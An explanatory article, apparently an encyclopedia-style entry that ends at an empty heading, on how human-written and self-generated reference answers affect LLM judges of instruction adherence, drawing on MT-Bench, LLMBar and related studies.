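# Reference Answers in AI Judging of Instruction Adherence: Human-Written and Self-Generated References

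## What a reference answer does in a judge's prompt

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model to grade the responses of others. It spread in 2023, when chat assistants had begun to answer open-ended requests that older grading methods handled badly. Human graders are slow and expensive. A program can verify a word count but not whether a travel post is engaging. Older automatic scores, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words a response shares with a reference answer, which is a poor measure when many different responses would be acceptable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 could replace human graders on such requests. With ties left out, its verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while two experts matched each other 81% of the time.

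The grading model, or judge, receives a prompt containing the instruction, one or more responses to grade, and some directions. Often the prompt also includes a reference answer, which is a sample response to the same instruction that is meant to help the judge and is not itself graded. The reference may come from a person, a more capable model or the judge itself. There is evidence that a reference keeps the judge focused on the task the user set, but also that it biases the judge toward whichever response resembles it, even when the reference is wrong or is only one of many good answers.

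### How researchers score a judge

Judging takes two main forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise choice, it picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. The two methods can disagree. As Li, Dong and colleagues note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge can give one response a 5 and another a 4, yet pick the second when comparing them directly. Most of the experiments on references and instructions use pairwise choice, partly because the good human-labelled datasets consist of response pairs.

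A judge's verdict on a pair of answers can depend on the order in which it sees them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the unstable verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, and the models are old, but judging every pair in both orders became the standard remedy.

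To measure a judge, researchers need pairs with a gold label, a record of which response is really better. Accuracy is then the share of verdicts that match the label, averaged over the two orders. For N pairs:

accuracy = (correct verdicts in the first order + correct verdicts in the swapped order) / 2N

When accuracy is averaged over both orders of each pair, a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. This average doesn't show how consistent the judge is. A judge that scores 75% might pick the same response in both orders on every pair and be wrong on a quarter of them, or it might be right in both orders on half the pairs and change its verdict with the order on the rest. Some studies therefore also report how often the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped.

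The gold label has to reflect instruction adherence, which means doing what the instruction asks. Preference also includes everything else a reader may like, such as warmth, detail and tidy formatting. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, give an example from an earlier dataset, AlpacaFarm. The instruction was to write a single yes-or-no question. One response asked whether the reader had eaten lunch, and the other asked whether the reader had attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction, but the dataset labels the lunch question as better. A judge that disagrees with this label has not misjudged adherence.

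Zeng and colleagues argue that such labels are subjective, citing low agreement between human annotators. Agreement was 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, and they put chance at 50%. The MT-Bench comparison is a little unfair because the 63% counts ties as a third option, which puts chance at 33%. Without ties, agreement is the 81% given above. Their general point about subjectivity still holds. If the labels mix adherence with taste, a judge's accuracy can't show whether a reference helped it interpret the instruction or predict what annotators liked.

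### What a reference is not

Li and colleagues describe the judge as a function of four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, references. The reference is thus a separate part of the prompt. In practice, people confuse it with three other things.

The opponent's responses in a win-rate benchmark are also called "references", which can cause confusion. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used automatic test of instruction-following models, reports how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a fixed "reference model", and its software stores the fixed model's responses as "reference outputs". The fixed model was text-davinci-003 in the first version and GPT-4 Turbo in the second. The judge isn't given any indication that the reference outputs are good, and it may prefer or reject them.

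Benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, or anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Matching every model against every other took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while using a single anchor took 16,500. In the same study, the strongest model, o3, made the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts could not separate the other models from each other. An excellent reference answer doesn't cause this problem, because no response has to beat it.

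*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the judge, in the same prompt, a baseline model's response as the opponent and a human-written answer as the reference. The paper also tested the human answers as the opponent, and all four judges strongly preferred the model-written text. Yet for three of the four, the same human answers raised agreement with human annotators when given as context.

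A reference also differs from a rubric or checklist. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as one specific criterion drawn from the instruction, which the judge answers with yes or no, and describes this as the prevailing way to evaluate instruction following. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy," GPT-4 wrote this checklist question for Zeng and colleagues: "Does the output provide exactly three tips for staying healthy?" A reference would instead be three actual tips, perhaps on sleep, vegetables and exercise. Because these tips are only one way to meet the requirement, the judge has to work out that a response must give three tips but need not mention vegetables, and much of the trouble with references comes from that step.

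Rubrics have their own problems. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in security reports and had judges grade the reports. Judges using hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports, but those using model-generated checks passed only 2 to 8%, mainly because the generated checks included requirements that weren't in the task.

A rubric and a reference answer each give a judge something the other doesn't. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models compose and edit texts, measured how often a judge's scores ranked responses as human raters did, first with both aids in the prompt and then with each removed in turn. On end-to-end writing, the judge agreed with the human raters 92% of the time with both, 72% without the rubric, and 56% without the reference. On the other three tasks, too, removing the reference lowered agreement more than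 removing the rubric did. The human raters scored overall quality, so these results are evidence about preference more than adherence.

Lastly, a reference answer can be confused with a few-shot example, which is a worked example of judging. A few-shot example presents a different question, two answers to it and a verdict, so that the judge can imitate the procedure. It contains no information about the current instruction. Zheng and colleagues put three such examples in the prompt, one in which A wins, one in which B wins and one tie, and GPT-4's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They kept the prompt without examples because the longer one cost four times as much and greater consistency need not mean greater accuracy.

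### Where references come from

A human-written reference is the most expensive kind. For *HREF*, Lyu and colleagues hired experts to write 4,258 instructions with answers. Few datasets include human-written references like these, so researchers often use a stronger-model reference, which comes from a model more capable than the judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, for instance, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write references for eleven less capable judge models. The same answers would be self-generated references if GPT-4o were the judge.

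Self-generated references require one extra call to the model and can be produced for any instruction. In Zeng and colleagues' procedure, which is typical, the judge first gets the instruction alone and is told to respond concisely. A second prompt then contains the instruction, the two candidates and the judge's earlier answer, under a heading that attributes it to "a strong AI assistant". Since that assistant is the judge itself, the heading might lead a weak judge to trust the answer more than it should. A model can also make a response-adapted reference by revising one of the candidate responses.

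In reference-free judging, the judge sees only the instruction and the candidates. Most studies measure a reference's effect against this baseline.

### The arithmetic problem in MT-Bench

Self-generated references were first used in LLM judging to fix a specific fault. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories including math, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded math problems it could solve. In one problem, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, for a total of $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. As judge, GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second candidate right. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem without the candidates' answers, it answered $280.

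The first remedy was to prompt the judge to solve the problem independently, step by step, before comparing the answers. This helped, but the candidate answers were already in the prompt while the judge worked. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, since the integers from −14 to 4 qualify. One candidate answered 19, while the other found the right range but miscounted it as 20. GPT-4 got 19 when asked the question separately, but as the judge it reproduced the second candidate's working almost word for word, arrived at 20 and marked the correct answer wrong.

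The second remedy was to have GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call, before it had seen any candidate. That answer then went into the grading prompt as a reference, with an instruction to compare both candidates with it first. Zheng and colleagues tested the three prompts on ten maths questions, using answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, presented in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. The default prompt failed in 14 of 20 trials, the step-by-step prompt in 6 and the reference-guided prompt in 3.

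The drop from 14 is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 6 and 3 could easily be, since it is only three trials on a handful of questions. The reference-guided prompt also added two things to the default prompt, a reference and a direction to compare against it. The questions were sums with a single right answer, which most instructions do not have.

The experiment does show that a reference can help without adding any knowledge. GPT-4 could already do the sums, and generating its answer in a separate call kept the candidates' mistakes from influencing it. Textbooks usually recommend references for another reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists reference-guided scoring as one of three common formats, along with pointwise and pairwise judging, and recommends it for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A self-generated reference cannot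 supply that knowledge, because a judge that cannot answer correctly will write a wrong reference and then grade by it.

### LLMBar, a test of adherence alone

Maths grading tests correctness, whereas LLMBar tests whether judges can recognise adherence to instructions. Zeng and colleagues built it from 419 pairs of responses, in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. The pairs are divided into a Natural set and an Adversarial set with four subsets. Pan and colleagues call LLMBar the first benchmark of its kind for instruction following, and many studies of references use it.

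| Set | Pairs | Where the worse response comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets, after filtering and edits by hand |
| Adversarial: Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| Adversarial: GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 invented |
| Adversarial: GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer |
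| Adversarial: Manual | 46 | Zeng and colleagues' own construction |

For the Natural set, Zeng and colleagues took pairs from older datasets and removed those in which neither response was objectively better, such as the lunch and meeting questions. They also repaired some pairs. For example, one instruction asked for a sentence to be "inverted", which could mean negating it or changing its word order, so they rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected one of the responses.

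The Adversarial set pairs a plain response that follows the instruction with a more attractive one that does not. For each instruction in the Neighbor subset, software retrieves the instruction closest in meaning that still falls below a similarity threshold, so the two tasks are similar but not the same. LLaMA-7B, a weak model, answers the original instruction. The competing response is the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person, so it tends to read better. GPTInst works in much the same way but with invented neighbours. For example, "smaller fish to fry" becomes "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT explains the wrong idiom. GPTOut was difficult to make because most of GPT-4's deliberately bad answers were either obviously bad or accidentally correct. The responses in one Manual pair answer a question about what happened in Catalonia on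 October 1, 2017. The better response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum, and the worse one is a paragraph on Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

Zeng and colleagues then filtered the candidate pairs using four judges based on ChatGPT, each of which voted on every pair in both orders. They dropped any pair for which most of the eight votes were correct, then checked the rest by hand. The remaining pairs are ones that ChatGPT tended to get wrong, so a ChatGPT judge's score below 50% on this set is partly a result of the selection. GPT-4 may instead have an advantage on GPTOut, where it wrote the bad responses.

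The labels are reliable. Members of the team who had not curated the data judged a sample of 80 pairs, two people to a pair, and agreed on 94% (18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs). Pan and colleagues object that the instructions are fairly simple and that most of the failures are artificial mismatches, which may not resemble the mistakes models make in use. These mismatches also make a correct reference especially helpful to a judge. In Neighbor and GPTInst, which make up 226 of the 319 Adversarial pairs, the worse response answers a different question, and comparing it with a sound answer to the real question makes that obvious.

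### One pair worked through

A pair from the Neighbor subset shows how this plays out. The instruction is "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The neighbouring instruction asks how one calculates the surface area of a cube in general. A cube has six square faces, so the answer to the real instruction is 6 × 4² = 96, and the better response consists of just that number. The worse response explains in two fluent sentences that the surface area is 6s² for a side of length s. It never uses the 4. (It also describes the method as "multiplying the length of any side of the cube by itself twice", which taken literally gives the volume.)

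A reference-free judge can go wrong here by rewarding explanation, since the explanation is correct and informative while a bare "96" looks curt. A reference reading "96" shows the judge that the task calls for a number, which the worse response lacks. It also shows that the number in the better response is correct, which the judge would otherwise have to work out for itself while reading a competing text. This second check can matter. LLaMA-7B's original answer was 144, and Zeng and colleagues found the error by hand and changed the answer to 96. With the unedited pair, the same reference would have shown that neither response gave the right answer.

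Suppose instead that the reference recites the formula. It contains no false statement, but it answers the neighbouring question and closely resembles the worse response. A judge that picks the candidate closer to the reference will choose the wrong one. If the judge still reads the instruction for itself, it can put 4 into the reference's formula, get 96 and choose correctly. The outcome depends on the judge's reliance, meaning how much it bases its verdict on closeness to the reference instead of its own reading of the task.

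Real references often fall between these two. A chat model might well write that the surface area is 6s², so a cube of side 4 has a surface area of 96. That text shares its final value with the better response and most of its wording with the worse one, so it helps if the judge goes by the value and misleads if the judge goes by the wording. A self-generated reference adds another risk. A judge that misreads the instruction as a request for the general method may misread it the same way when writing the reference, which will then reinforce the error.

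## When a reference should raise accuracy and when it should lower it

In the cube example, the outcome depended on which candidate the reference resembled and how much the judge relied on that resemblance. The simple algebraic model below combines these two factors. It is only an illustration, not taken from any study of judging, and its numbers are not fitted to data.

### A simple model of accuracy

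Take a set of response pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. Let a be the judge's accuracy without a reference. Let g be the share of pairs in which the reference lies closer to the response that follows the instruction. Suppose that on a random fraction λ of the pairs the judge simply picks the response closer to the reference, and that on the rest it judges as if it had no reference. Then λ is its reliance, and

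accuracy = λg + (1 − λ)a = a + λ(g − a)

References raise a judge's accuracy only if g, the share of pairs on which they point to the right response, is greater than a, the judge's accuracy without them. How much the judge relies on them affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. Whether a set of references helps therefore depends on the judge. References that point to the right response on 75% of pairs would help a judge that gets 62% right alone and harm one that gets 85%.

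A weak judge might have a = 0.617, the average score of eleven open models on LLMBar-Adversarial when Shi and colleagues gave them Zeng and colleagues' plain prompt. If g is 0.88 and λ is 0.5, its accuracy rises to about 0.75. A strong judge with a = 0.85 and the same λ would fall to about 0.53, barely better than chance, if someone tampered with the references so that only a fifth of them were closer to the right response.

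The values of g and λ here are guesses, and a single benchmark score could not determine them. The weak judge's gain of 13 points would also follow from g = 0.75 and λ = 1. The two explanations give different scores only when the references are bad. At g = 0.2, the half-reliant judge would score 41% and the fully reliant one 20%. A gain with good references therefore doesn't show how much harm bad ones would do, which is a reason to run tampering experiments as well.

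One also cannot infer g from the ability of whoever wrote the reference. Shi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B judge with references from two much smaller models. It scored 80.3% with no reference, 85.0% with references from Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B. Even a mediocre reference may be enough for the judge to notice that a candidate answers a different question.

### When reliance varies

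In the model, the judge relies on good and bad references equally, but real judges sometimes don't. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a question-answering test in which the reference answers were swapped for ones that contradicted what the judge models had learned in training. The judges often failed to grade by the reference, although that was their task.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary use. A hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which in the dataset was meant to ask something like who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response explained that the boy and girl characters have no names. The judge ignored the reference and marked the response correct, an understandable mistake.

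Suppose this kind of scepticism leads the strong judge above to rely on only a tenth of the references that point to the wrong response, while it still relies on half of those that point to the right one. If its own errors are equally common with both kinds of reference, its accuracy is about 0.80 instead of 0.53. However, a judge that discounts whatever contradicts it will also discount correct references on the pairs it would get wrong on its own, and those are the only pairs on which a reference can raise its score.

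The model also assumes that the reference does not change the judge's own reading of the task. But a reference that supplies a missing step, as the formula could in the cube example, raises *a*, so it may help even when *g* is below *a*.

### Errors that the judge and its own reference share

A single average for g hides the risk, already seen in the cube example, that a self-generated reference repeats the judge's own misreading. Such references are likely to be worst on the very pairs the judge gets wrong. To see the effect, split g into g_right, its value on pairs the unaided judge gets right, and g_wrong, its value on pairs the judge gets wrong. The gain is then the errors repaired minus the correct verdicts spoiled:

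gain = λ[(1 − a)g_wrong − a(1 − g_right)]

Let a = 0.8, g_right = 0.95, g_wrong = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. The judge alone gets 80 of 100 pairs right. Adding the reference corrects five of the 20 errors but makes two of the 80 correct verdicts wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%.

Averaged over all 100 pairs, this reference points to the right response 86% of the time. Someone who knew only that average would expect it to repair 8.6 of the 20 errors instead of five. They would also expect it to spoil more correct verdicts, so they would still predict the correct net gain. An outside reference that stayed at 95% on the difficult pairs would repair 9.5 errors and bring accuracy to 87.5%. If the judge is very accurate, shared errors can turn the gain into a loss. With a = 0.95 and everything else the same, the reference spoils about 2.4 verdicts per hundred and repairs about 1.3.

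*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring this split. Eleven models graded single answers as correct or incorrect, once after step-by-step reasoning and once with the judge's own earlier answer as a reference. The paper then sorts the results by whether that earlier answer was right.

On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, judges without a reference were too lenient, marking 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than actually were. The reference largely corrected this when the judge knew the answer. On questions that the judge had answered correctly and the candidate had not, F1 scores (a measure of grading accuracy on which 1 is perfect) rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse. Overall, the reference helped judges that could answer more than about half of the questions,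 though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

Those questions each had one correct answer, and the judges graded one response at a time. On LLMBar-Adversarial, Shi and colleagues' eleven judges averaged 66.7% with their own references and 66.3% with GPT-4o's, under the same prompt. If shared errors mattered much there, references from a stronger model should have beaten the judges' own. Perhaps these judges mostly interpret the instruction correctly and go wrong because the worse response looks better, in which case their own references would help them identify the better response about as well as GPT-4o's do. GPT-4o's results as a judge weakly suggest shared errors. It scored 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after people had corrected some of them, but that is a difference of only about five pairs in 319.

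### The reference hidden in reference-free judging

Taking the reference out of the prompt may not free a judge from comparing responses with a model answer. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric contains one implicitly. A text generator can be described as a function that takes an input x and a possible output y and returns a score, together with a search for the output that scores highest. A reference-free metric M also takes x and y and returns a score. It is therefore the same kind of function, and it too has a favourite output:

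y*(x) = the output y that maximises M(x, y)

Evaluating a system with M then amounts to using one generator to evaluate another. The metric favours systems that resemble its own generator, and it penalises a response that is better than y* because that response differs from y*. This argument does not apply to a reference-based metric, because it needs a third input, the reference, which the system under test never sees.

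Deutsch and colleagues tested this on two translation metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE, and a summarisation metric, QuestEval. For each metric, they searched for the outputs it scored highest, then used these as "pseudo-references" and scored other systems by how closely their outputs matched them. The resulting scores had average correlations of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 with the metrics' own scores. The highest-scoring outputs were not always good. One German sentence means that a man is not ill but has quite a hangover, and the word for hangover, *Kater*, also means "cat". Prism-src scored "he has only one powerful cat" above the human translation.

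The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two sensible measures of quality will tend to agree on which systems are good whether or not either is biased. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues (2021), which found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too highly for resembling its own output. Prism-src's scores for human translations are stronger evidence. From German to English, it scored all but one of the machine systems above the human reference. This bias was milder in COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings of translations.

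The argument applies only loosely to a language model judge. When the judge compares two responses side by side, its choices need not come from a fixed score, so it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But suppose it did behave as Deutsch and colleagues describe, always picking the candidate closer to y*, and then wrote y* down as a reference. The reference would point to the right response on exactly the pairs the judge already got right. In the terms used above, g_right would be 1 and g_wrong would be 0, so the gain would be zero at any level of reliance.

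A self-generated reference can therefore help only if the answer a model writes differs from the one implicit in its verdicts. Lin and colleagues' data suggest that the two often differ. They correlated whether a judge could answer a question with whether it correctly graded an answer to that question, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. Without a reference, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the judge's own answer in the prompt, it was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33. The reference makes verdicts depend more on whether the model can answer the question, which can raise or lower accuracy.

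### Why an answer written first can help

It may still seem odd that a model can help itself by writing down something it could have worked out anyway. This is more puzzling given the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot add information to it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses this result to argue that no judge, however capable, can recover a distinction that its input does not contain. A model produces a self-generated reference from the instruction, so the reference contains only information that was already in the instruction or the model.

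But the inequality limits what a perfect reader could extract, and real judges are far from that limit. On LLMBar-Adversarial, people nearly always agreed on which response was better, while the open models were often wrong. The instruction and the two responses evidently contain enough information to decide, but a weak judge needs help using it when the wrong response is polished.

Writing the reference before the judge sees the candidates' answers helps because mistakes in those answers cannot influence it. The MT-Bench maths problems showed that such mistakes can mislead a judge.

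People have a similar weakness. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against showing human assessors a machine's answer before they have formed a view. It cites Agudo and colleagues (2024), who found that people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. A reference can influence a judge in the same way, since the judge sees it before deciding. Writing an answer first replaces the candidates' influence with the reference's, which is an improvement only if the reference is the better guide.

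Extra computation by itself seems to account for a minority of the gain from a self-generated reference, at least on pairs built around a tempting wrong answer. In *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored 72.6% on all of LLMBar in a single reference-free pass and 74.9% when the verdicts of three such passes were combined by vote. With its own answer as a reference, which takes only two calls, it scored 79.9%.

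### Many good answers to one instruction

The main theoretical argument against references is the one-to-many problem. Many different responses can satisfy one instruction, and a reference is only one of them. If 96 is the only acceptable answer, matching the reference is the same as following the instruction. But a travel post or a summary can follow the instruction without resembling the reference, or resemble the reference without following the instruction.

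In the earlier example, the instruction is to give three tips for staying healthy, and the reference lists sleep, vegetables and exercise. One candidate gives three tips, on handwashing, stretching and regular check-ups. The other gives five, on sleep, vegetables, exercise, water and sunlight. Only the first follows the instruction, but the second is much closer to the reference. A judge that matches content against the reference will therefore choose the wrong response, even though the reference is accurate and follows the instruction perfectly.

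When the judge scores one response at a time, a reference does a different kind of harm, because an unusual but valid response loses points for being unlike it. Kumar and colleagues describe how this can happen with news summaries. Two faithful summaries may select different facts from an article, so a judge that checks one against the other reports the unsupported sentences as errors. In their experiments, a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article, whereas references helped on questions with a single answer. In a pairwise comparison, two valid responses can both differ from the reference without harm, since only the difference in their closeness to it affects the verdict.

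The number of acceptable answers therefore does not determine g by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's direct answers work well as references on LLMBar because each instruction there has a single golden response. That seems too strong, since there are many good ways to explain an idiom such as "smaller fish to fry". A reference can word the explanation differently from the better response and still be more similar to that response than to an explanation of "bigger fish to fry". The one-to-many problem causes errors in pairs where the worse response attempts the right task, shares the reference's content or style, and breaks a requirement that the resemblance does not reveal.

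## Benchmark tests of references the judge writes itself

Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar in 2023 and used it to compare several ways of prompting a judge, including the self-generated reference that Zheng and colleagues had tried on maths problems a few months earlier. The judges were GPT-4, PaLM 2, LLaMA-2-70B, ChatGPT and Falcon-180B. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are out of date. The comparison between prompts is still useful because it shows how much a reference adds to kinds of help that need less computation, and for which pairs of responses.

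### GPT-4's ten-point gain

The plain prompt asks the judge to pick the better response without explaining why. Zeng and colleagues then added three rules. Under these rules, the judge should put precise execution of the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail, fault a response for containing more or less than the instruction asks for, and ignore the order of the responses. In addition to the rules, the judge could get its own answer as a reference. It could also get "metrics", which are up to three questions about the instruction that it had written beforehand.

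The table gives percent accuracy on the Adversarial set. Each figure is the unweighted average across its four subsets, which differ in size.

| Judge | Plain | Rules | Rules + reference | Rules + metrics | Rules + metrics + reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 47.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
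| LLaMA-2-70B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 37.3 | 38.9 |

Zeng and colleagues report a gain of around ten points for GPT-4 from combining rules, metrics and the reference. The rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points. Adding the reference to the rules gains 1.8 points, and adding it to the rules and metrics together gains 0.8. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored each response individually from 0 to 9, and adding the reference to the rules gained 0.7 points.

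A reference might help more when the judge doesn't have the rules, since rules and references both direct the judge's attention to the task. Zeng and colleagues never tested a reference without the rules. Zhang and colleagues did find a larger gain in *RevisEval*, but their GPT-4 had more errors to correct. It started well below the 83.7% that Zeng and colleagues' GPT-4 averaged over all the subsets with rules alone.

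### Right once or right twice

Even the 1.8 points look less solid once the order of the responses comes into it. Zeng and colleagues also report each judge's consistency after the swap. If the verdict on a pair changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders is therefore

right in both orders = accuracy − (1 − consistency) / 2

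Applying this to each subset and adding up the pairs gives the following counts for GPT-4, out of 319.

| GPT-4's prompt | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 210 | 34 | 75 |
| Rules | 246 | 25 | 48 |
| Rules + reference | 246 | 36 | 37 |
| Rules + metrics + reference | 254 | 31 | 34 |

The rules added 36 pairs that the judge got right in both orders, while the reference added none. The reference only shifted a net 11 pairs from wrong in both orders to right in only one. That is some improvement, but anyone who accepts a verdict only if it survives swapping the order, which is common practice, would have gained nothing from GPT-4's references on this test.

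The same calculation gives mixed results for the weaker judges. With a reference, the number of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 162 to 168 for PaLM 2 and from 29 to 32 for ChatGPT, but fell from 64 to 45 for Falcon-180B, which mostly chose by position anyway.

### Where the reference helped and where it hurt

The gains come mainly from the two subsets in which the worse response answers a different question. When ChatGPT had its own reference as well as the rules, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 28.0% on Neighbor and from 26.6% to 32.1% on GPTInst. LLaMA-2's rose by ten points on Neighbor. This pattern would be expected if a reference helps the judge see that one candidate has misread the task.

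In the other two subsets, GPTOut and Manual, the worse response often attempts the right task but does it badly. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 37.2% on GPTOut and from 34.8% to 29.3% on Manual. PaLM 2 improved on three subsets but fell from 65.2% to 59.8% on Manual. Each loss was only four or five verdicts out of more than 90, while ChatGPT's gain on Neighbor was 23 verdicts out of 268. The losses might be noise, but a reference would likely mislead the judge on some pairs.

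One GPTOut pair has the instruction "Make up a nickname for me." The response labelled better asks the user for an interesting fact to base the nickname on. The worse one offers the nickname "Nickname". A model that answers this instruction directly will most likely produce a nickname, and its reference will then look more like the worse response. (One could also dispute the label, since the first response supplies no nickname at all.)

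ChatGPT's low scores suggest that it relied little on its own references. If those references pointed to the right response on only 60% of the Neighbor pairs, which seems a modest assumption for short everyday instructions, the rise from 19.4% to 28.0% would put its reliance at about 0.2 under the simple formula given earlier. Weak judges may write a usable answer and then largely ignore it when the wrong response is more polished.

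On LLMBar's Natural set, which is closer to ordinary use, self-generated references raised only PaLM 2's score, from 83.0% to 85.5%. GPT-4 stayed at 95.5% and ChatGPT at 81.5%, while LLaMA-2 fell from 80.5% to 76.5% and Falcon from 74.0% to 68.0%.

### A short reference for short answers

Length confounds these results. Zeng and colleagues' prompt asked for a concise reference, and in many of the Adversarial pairs, including the cube and Catalonia examples, the response that follows the instruction is also the shorter one. In those pairs, a judge could choose correctly by picking the response closer in length to the reference, without considering the reference's content.

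Some of the gain could therefore come from length. The rule against saying more than the instruction asks for also pushes the judge toward shorter responses. Length can't explain all of the gain, since the responses in some pairs, such as the two explanations of fish idioms, are about equally long, but how much it explains is unknown. Two tests that Zeng and colleagues did not run could help find out. One would give the judge a concise reference and a long one with the same content. The other would give it a concise answer to an unrelated instruction, which should help only if brevity itself improves the judging.

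Chat models tend to answer at length unless told otherwise, so someone who copies the method but leaves out the request for brevity may get references that resemble the longer, worse responses.

### Adding in base 9

The most dramatic result in the LLMBar paper comes from a small extra test. Zeng and colleagues gave the judge two-digit additions, such as 75 + 48, with the instruction to treat all numbers as base 9. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right.

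In the ones place, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next place, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so the answer is 134. The base 9 numbers 75 and 48 are 68 and 44 in base 10, and their sum is 112, which matches 134 in base 9 (81 + 27 + 4). The wrong response is presented as base 9 addition but uses base 10 throughout, which gives 123.

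With the rules alone, GPT-4 chose correctly 21.3% of the time, so it usually preferred the familiar base-10 sum. Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict raised its accuracy only to 22.2%. When it used metrics and a reference it had written itself, it chose correctly 93.5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues tested the metrics and the reference only in combination, so either could have produced the whole gain. A reference with the right sum would settle which response is correct, but GPT-4 may often have got the sum wrong. To keep the test from being too easy for GPT-4, they picked problems it could solve after seeing 16 worked examples but had got wrong with none, one, two or four. GPT-4 had no worked examples when it wrote its references. If it failed again in the same way, many of them would have given a wrong answer, such as 123, and pointed to the wrong response.

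GPT-4 may have done better on its second attempt, or the metrics may explain most of the result. A question about whether the response carries in base 9 would have the judge check a single-digit sum, which is easier than solving the problem. Distinguishing between these explanations would require results for the metrics alone and the reference alone, and a count of the correct references.

Results from the other judges fit the view that the combination helps when the judge can do the sum itself. On the same additions in base 10, PaLM 2 rose from 46.3% to 92.6% and ChatGPT from 50.0% to 71.3%. In base 9, PaLM 2 fell from 55.6% to 52.8% and ChatGPT from 50.0% to 46.3%. GPT-4's base 9 result is the exception, and unfortunately the references used for it were not scored.

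### Counting words and avoiding letters

A second extra test covers instructions with a constraint on wording, such as a response of exactly 23 words, one that ends with "consequence" or one that never uses the letter f. The instruction puts the constraint ahead of quality. In each of the 89 pairs, a weak model's response happens to satisfy the constraint and a better-written response breaks it. Combining metrics with a reference raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.6% to 55.6%, not far above chance. ChatGPT gained one point and LLaMA-2 lost one.

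A reference seems unlikely to help much with constraints such as an exact word count. Even if the judge writes a reference on the topic in exactly 23 words, it still has to count the words in each candidate. The same would be true with a perfect reference written by a person. For many such constraints, a few lines of code would be more reliable than any judge.

The combination did better on instructions that deliberately ask for an unhelpful response. ChatGPT had kept choosing the helpful response, but its score rose from 20.3% to 69.5% with the combination. Again, it is unclear which half of the combination was responsible.

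### Twenty-five open models

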